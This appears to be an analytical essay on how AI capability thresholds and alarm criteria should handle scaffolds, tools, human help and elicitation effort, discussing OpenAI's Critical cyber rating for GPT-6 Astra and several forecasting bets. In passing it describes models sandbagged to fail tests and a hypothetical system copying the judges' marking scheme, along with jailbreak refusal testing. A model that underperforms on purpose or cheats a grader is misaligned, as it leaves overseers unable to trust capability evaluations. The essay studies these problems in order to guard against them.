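| Google DeepMind | "Frontier AI models" | Suitable scaffolding (2025 wording) | Early-warning tests | The company |
| EU code | General-purpose model with systemic risk | State of the art; at least what misusers and ordinary users would have | Safety margin | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
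| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Model above 10^26 training operations | None | Developers must keep their frameworks up to date | The developer; the states enforce its duties |

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI already monitored training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models used tools. Before settling whether Astra had reached the threshold, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Its precautions therefore applied to the model with tools, whether or not its thresholds are defined that way.

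On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) said this meant that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the qualification about tools and access. However, when *Path to Astra* restates the formal threshold, it omits the words "tool-augmented", and both routes begin with "the model".

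OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence:

- On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, Astra scored 100%.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found two previously unknown flaws along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

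Astra's published benchmark results came from the version with access to Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not from the default product. OpenAI tested the safeguards separately. On its set of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI was right to measure capabilities and safeguards separately, because a refusal hides a capability without removing it.

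The first route to Critical concerns a model with tools, which rules out the objection that the scaffold was responsible for the result. The comparison with Sol also suggests that the model made a large difference, assuming that both ran in the same scaffold. *Path to Astra* doesn't describe the scaffold, the number of attempts or how much work the experts did, and defers further detail about testing to the system card.

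Most of those omissions are tolerable for a claim that a capability exists, because reliable success under one set of conditions is enough. The experts' involvement is a bigger problem, because the first route requires success "without human intervention", and "expert-led" could mean anything from choosing the target to steering the search. The route also requires success against "many" critical systems, while the examples from the expert assessments are one browser and one operating system. On a strict reading, the published evidence falls somewhat short of the threshold. But the framework lets OpenAI consider all the evidence, including what it doesn't publish, and OpenAI treated the threshold as met. The rating is good publicity for a security product, but it also brought delays and restrictions, which makes it more credible than if it had no downside for OpenAI.

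This gap is wider in the reports about a later model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model that OpenAI released to a few vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI said its researchers used the model to find 81 serious Firefox flaws, and that it "helped" develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Those are impressive results for skilled people using a model, but they aren't evidence of what the model does when nobody intervenes.

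### Forecasting questions and bets

A company can interpret its own threshold, but a forecasting question has to be settled publicly, for people who have staked points or money on the answer. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, when given images of the pages. It also has to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in less than 100 hours of play.

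The question required the system to be "unified", to exclude one "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks. The system should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game. This requirement addresses most objections that the scaffold, rather than the model, achieved the result. A program that sends the exam to a language model and the game to a separate game-playing network would fail, while one model in a general-purpose scaffold, with memory and a loop, should pass. A scaffold that gave the model a text map, as Gemini's did for Pokémon, would break the rule about playing from the screen.

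The condition is hard to apply to a model that writes its own specialised program. Suppose a model fails when it plays the game directly, then writes a program that plays well and describes the program's progress aloud. The model passes the test of explaining itself, but the part that plays the game is specialised for one of the tasks. The condition was written with systems assembled by people in mind, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a model may assemble the system itself.

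Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published the terms of a bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, including learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

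The bet concerns "AI systems", so Marcus couldn't refuse to pay because the winning system used a code interpreter or a checking loop. It would also be odd for him to object, since he has long argued for hybrid systems. The terms are less clear about human help. The books, screenplays and discoveries on the list must come with "little or no human involvement", and the judges would have to decide whether a research plan that an engineer wrote into the prompts counts as involvement.

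An older bet handles tools better than either of these. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Their rules define a computer as any nonbiological intelligence, including both hardware and software, that may use any kind of technology but has no biological human inside. Kapor therefore could not object that a scaffold had produced the answers. Few alarm criteria could use this definition unchanged, because it would also include a program filled with answers prepared for the judges. The judges in this bet guard against that by asking whatever they like for hours.

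### What test reports leave out

All these texts depend on honest reports of how hard the testers tried, and critics say developers report too little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made the broadest version of this complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe. He also argued that they elicit capabilities too weakly and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much the weak elicitation matters.

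The second complaint is more serious when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. If readers don't know how many attempts the testers made or whether the model had tools, they can't judge how much a failure means and have to trust the developer's conclusion.

Anthropic's record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that it was now tracking such gaps. It had also finished one set of evaluations three days late to allow better elicitation, and in response it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

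Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. Its reassurance is harder to accept because the public note gives no argument for "low", and the near-doubling of Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on software repairs shows that one was needed. The increase doesn't show that Anthropic's verdicts were wrong.

By February 2026, the company was less confident. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In response, it began writing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it no longer relied on the capability assessment alone.

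OpenAI's disclosure rules commit it to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing a major model, but they don't specifically require it to report scaffolds, attempts or working time. OpenAI may also redact material to protect safety or intellectual property, which is a fair reason to withhold a scaffold built for attacking computers but hardly applies to the number of attempts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, approves of the framework's clearer structure but objects that the parts on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

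## What a criterion must specify about scaffolds and effort

The invented criterion about research, "I will be alarmed when an AI completes, without human help, a research project that takes an expert a month", has many of the same gaps as the published thresholds, and it is short enough to repair in full. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research covers AI that people can use to do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. An alternative version covers AI that "by any mechanism" dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024. Under that wording, as under OpenAI's test of its own pace, a speedup counts even if the scaffold is responsible for it.

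Karnofsky also wants every tripwire to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that developers could run in principle. The test must show roughly how close a model can come to the capability when people use the model effectively. He doesn't specify how much effort effective use takes, and an alarm criterion has to.

### The sentence, clause by clause

The numbers in this version are illustrative.

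| Clause | Wording | Dismissal it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "An AI" means a model with its scaffold and tools. The same model in a plain interface, with a command line and no other help, has its own threshold. | "The scaffold did it" |
| Scaffold | Any scaffold or tool may take part unless its authors have seen the test projects or it contains plans, hints or code for them. | "The scaffold did it" |
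| Human help | People may start a run and restart it after a crash. They may not advise the system, correct it or choose among its results, and it may not hire anyone. | "The scaffold did it", where people had steered it |
| Effort | A failure counts only after five experienced engineers have spent three months and $1 million of computing on practice projects. They may fine-tune the model and must have a version that doesn't refuse. | "It cannot do it" |
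| Projects | The test uses twenty machine-learning projects that each took an expert about a month and whose results nobody has published. | Both |
| Attempts | The system gets one attempt at each project, may spend up to $30,000 of computing on it, and submits one result. Ten successes reach the threshold, and five or fewer count as a failure. | Both |
| Comparisons | Testers also run the model in the plain interface, and a weaker model in the same scaffold. | "The scaffold did it" |
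| Judge | Three researchers with no ties to the developer mark the results, mixed with the experts' own and without labels. | Both |
| Expiry | A failure lapses after six months, or sooner if a new scaffold clearly raises the model's practice scores. | "It cannot do it" |

The plain interface includes a command line, so it is slightly more than a bare model in the strict sense. The criterion also needs a rule for fine-tuning. A sensible rule would treat the fine-tuned version as the same model if the extra training used less than 1% of the original training compute and none of the test projects.

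The scaffold clause bars any scaffold built with knowledge of these twenty projects, but it allows one built for research in general, because a company that wanted to automate research would use one. METR (2024) followed a similar rule when it measured the effect of its own elicitation, using only tasks that it had not used to build or train its agents. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that evaluators can share data on a representative subset of tasks and still keep a secret test set. Here, they could publish the practice projects and keep the twenty test projects secret.

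This test bans hiring because a system could otherwise pay a scientist to do the project. The ban differs from METR's protocol, which counts a system as autonomous even if it gets people's help by hiring or manipulating them. METR's rule is right for a protocol about danger, since the harm happens either way.

### How much effort, and how many successes

According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes practice at the UK government's AI Security Institute, malicious users differ in their skill at eliciting a model, their knowledge of the field and the computing they can afford. A budget stated only in money leaves out the first two. The five engineers should therefore include people who have done machine-learning research, or nobody on the team will notice when the model generates a good idea but doesn't pursue it.

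METR recommends a computing budget for each attempt of at least twice what the human labour would cost. If an expert's month costs $15,000, the minimum budget is $30,000. At that budget, the 60 attempts in the main test and the two comparisons cost at most $1.8 million. The engineers and their practice runs bring the total to roughly $3 million, in line with the "few million dollars" that METR had in mind for its protocol. A system that succeeded half the time could cost up to $60,000 per finished project, four times the expert's price. Karnofsky's tripwire requires the AI's cost to be similar to that of human work, so this criterion could be met while automated research was still uneconomic. Somebody who worries only about AI replacing researchers should set a lower cap.

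The version without refusals matters because a refusal is weak evidence of inability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause serious cyber harm. Its definition of inability requires that the system couldn't do the task "even absent any safeguards".

The engineers should also publish their practice scores at the end of each month. As *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks. If the scores are still rising when the three months end, the failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the testers should say so.

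The two cut-offs follow a suggestion by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of their invented examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it, because the test is much easier than laboratory work.

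The research criterion leaves a gap between five and ten successes to allow for luck. A system with a true success rate of 50% would finish five or fewer of twenty projects about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would finish ten or more about 5% of the time. Six to nine successes are inconclusive, so the testers need to run more projects and correct the statistics for having looked at the results halfway.

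The criterion must also define "a month" carefully. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who have too little time, poor tools or weak incentives set an artificially low standard for the AI to beat. The projects should therefore come from experts who worked in their own field with their usual equipment and recorded their hours.

A failure to elicit a capability can become outdated. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people sometimes bring out a model's hidden capabilities long after its release. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much improvements in elicitation will raise a model's performance over the next three to six months, or twelve to twenty-four if they plan to publish its weights. Engineers who write safety cases, the structured arguments that a nuclear plant or a railway is safe enough to run, already work this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains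 that a safety case stays in use from the start of development until decommissioning. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer should monitor for new kinds of attack and write down in advance how it will revise the argument if one appears.

### Two thresholds with separate responses

The system and the model in its plain interface have the same target, ten projects out of twenty, but reaching it means something different for each. Karnofsky's if-then commitments attach a response to every capability, so a criterion with two thresholds needs two responses, both written down before the test.

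| Threshold | A commentator's response | A developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| The system finishes ten projects | She supports compulsory outside oversight of automated research | It monitors all research use and doesn't publish the weights |
| The model finishes ten in the plain interface | She also withdraws her forecast that general AI is decades away | It also protects the weights as if a thief needed nothing else, and tests the model in other fields |

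A developer shouldn't publish a model's weights even if the model succeeds only with a scaffold, because other engineers could write a similar one. Success in the plain interface counts towards both thresholds, since anyone who has the scaffold can switch it off.

After a success with a scaffold, someone who makes the second dismissal, "the scaffold did it," may be right that the model threshold has not been met. But the system threshold has its own response, which everyone who signed the criterion agreed to in advance, and the dismissal is not a reason to withhold it.

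The form can still fail if the author makes the first response trivial. A sceptic could readily sign "If the system succeeds, I will follow developments with interest" because it commits them to nothing. Readers should examine the responses as closely as the thresholds.

### Four invented results

Each number is the number of projects finished out of twenty.

| Result | Plain interface | Permitted scaffold | Scaffold written for these projects | Verdict |
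|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a scaffold | 11 | 14 | Not run | Both thresholds reached |
| Success only with a general-purpose scaffold | 2 | 13 | Not run | System threshold reached; model ability absent at this budget |
| Success only with a task-specific scaffold | 2 | 4 | 15 | Both abilities absent at this budget |
| Failure on a small budget | 0 | 0 | Not run | Not established |

In the top row, the verdict would be the same if the system had finished only eight projects. In the second row, the run with the weaker model still matters. If that model had finished twelve projects in the same scaffold, the verdict on the system would not change, but we would also learn that an older and perhaps cheaper model had reached the threshold. The comparison affects how people explain the alarm and how widely they apply the response, but it can't justify withdrawing the alarm.

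The third result shouldn't count toward the system threshold if the scaffold's builder read the twenty projects and wrote a research plan for each into the prompts, because working out what to do was part of each project and a person did it. She will probably still announce the result as a success, and the model's carrying out fifteen of those plans is impressive and deserves publication. It might even meet a different criterion, about AI speeding up the work of human researchers. If she believes that her scaffold contains a general method, she can run it unchanged on twenty new projects that she hasn't seen. Ten successes there would reach the system threshold.

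In the last result, the system finished no projects. Suppose that one engineer spent a week on that test and used the commercial version of the model, which refused several projects. The system in the row above had four successes with the task-specific scaffold excluded, yet that row supports a stronger claim of inability because more effort went into the test. If a test would probably miss a capability, not finding it is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

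*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, in which a developer claims that its system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans and colleagues say that drawing this conclusion from a failed test requires a further claim, that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. They also list possible "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. A single engineer working for a week with a model that refuses doesn't represent what a research company would do, so the further claim is false and the failed test doesn't establish inability.

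"Not established" therefore means that nobody should cite the result as evidence of inability or as a reason for alarm. A commentator can wait for a better test, but a developer that has promised to show its model is safe still needs evidence that it is. "Absent" is a stronger verdict, but it always comes with conditions. If the engineers in the third row finished testing on 1 October 2026, the full verdict, valid until 1 April 2027, is that the system lacks the ability at a budget of five engineers, three months and $1 million of computing.

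### Objections

A criterion can persuade only people who read it, and hardly anyone will read nine clauses. The author can publish a short version, such as "I will be alarmed when a model, in software that nobody prepared for the purpose, finishes half of a set of month-long research projects", and put the clauses in an annex. McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem with a 28-item standard. They supply a three-page template and find that a few sentences are enough for many of the items. The annex is for disagreements about a result, but it binds only those who accepted it beforehand, and long terms give an unwilling reader more to dispute. I see no complete solution for the wider public, because a careful criterion will probably persuade fewer people than a startling demonstration would.

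A developer that wants its model to fail can use up a required effort budget by letting five engineers waste three months, and it can train the model to do badly on this kind of test. METR's guidelines contain several checks that make this harder. Testers apply the whole procedure to an older model whose abilities they already know, and a surprisingly low score suggests that the procedure is at fault. Frequent failures on easy tasks also suggest poor elicitation. Testers may exclude or repeat runs they judge faulty, but if this significantly lowers the total score, METR treats it as evidence of gaming. A criterion could also include a reward for any outside team that beats the official score. All of these checks require access to the model, and the developer decides who gets access to an unreleased one. If it refuses access, the verdict on a failure should be "not established", however much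 money it reports having spent.

Three million dollars is also a lot to spend on a model that may be nowhere near the threshold. Karnofsky suggests starting with cheaper tests that a model would have to pass if it could do well on the limit eval. The testers could begin with projects that take an expert a day. On the same assumptions about pay, twenty attempts would cost about $29,000 in computing, and only models that finished most of them would go on to the full test. This saves money on the test projects, but the testers would still need to elicit carefully, because poor elicitation can make a capable model fail an easy test too.

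The worry about spreading dangerous methods is harder to address. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave hazardous details out of a public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. This addresses publication, but the testers have still built the thing they were testing for. If five engineers get a model to do month-long research projects, their company has an automated researcher, and the engineers know how to make another. A company that was going to build one anyway loses little by testing for it first. An outside group with no such plans may have no safe way to find out whether the capability exists, and it might reasonably settle for a weaker test and a lower threshold.

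Engineers will invent scaffolds that nobody can list in advance, so the scaffold clause names only what is forbidden. A new design is permitted unless it contains knowledge of the projects. Some cases will still be unclear. For example, a scaffold might store lessons from thousands of customers' research and use them in later work. Its developers have never seen the twenty projects, but one of the customers may have worked on something very similar. The clause doesn't settle whether the stored lessons count as hints, so somebody will have to decide after the result is in.

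### Clarifying a criterion or escaping it

Changing a criterion after a result is sometimes legitimate. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to register their interpretations in advance, partly to prevent goalpost-shifting, but allow later changes if the developer openly acknowledges them. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general protocol for registering AI evaluations. Registration lets readers see that a rule has changed, though they still have to judge whether the change was fair.

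Suppose a system finishes eleven of the twenty projects, and somebody then discovers that the answers to four of the twenty had been online for a year. The author removes those four for every system ever tested and requires eight successes out of the remaining sixteen. The new system loses three successes and still reaches the threshold with eight. An older system had passed with ten successes, but four were on leaked projects, so it now has six and its verdict changes. The change to the criterion is a clarification because it carries out the original requirement that nobody had published the results, and the author applied it to old and new results without knowing which verdicts would survive.

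Suppose she responds to the eleven successes by excluding any scaffold that keeps notes for more than a week. She words the rule to cover all systems, past and future, but no earlier system had kept notes that long, so the rule changes only the result she disliked. Her original purpose doesn't support the rule either, since human researchers keep notes for years. Wording a rule to cover every system isn't enough if the author chose it by looking at what it would exclude.

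A rule that affects only one result can still be fair. If a system found the judges' marking scheme on the test computer and copied from it, the criterion's author would be right to disqualify that run, even if no other system had done so. She would have done the same to a system she had hoped would succeed. It helps to ask whether she would accept the new rule if it turned a failure into a success, and whether its justification was in the criterion before the result. Someone who set an 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 in March and added "on the Standard harness" in September could apply the addition to every model, but she would need something written in March to show that the harness mattered to her then.

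The author is badly placed to answer these questions about herself, so the criterion should leave the decision to its judges. The timing also matters. In its protocol, METR expects that the right response to crossing an early threshold will often be to pause and develop better tests, but warns that developers may then face intense pressure to build tests that give the result they want. A developer can develop better tests without giving in to that pressure if the agreed response stays in force while independent experts examine the new test.
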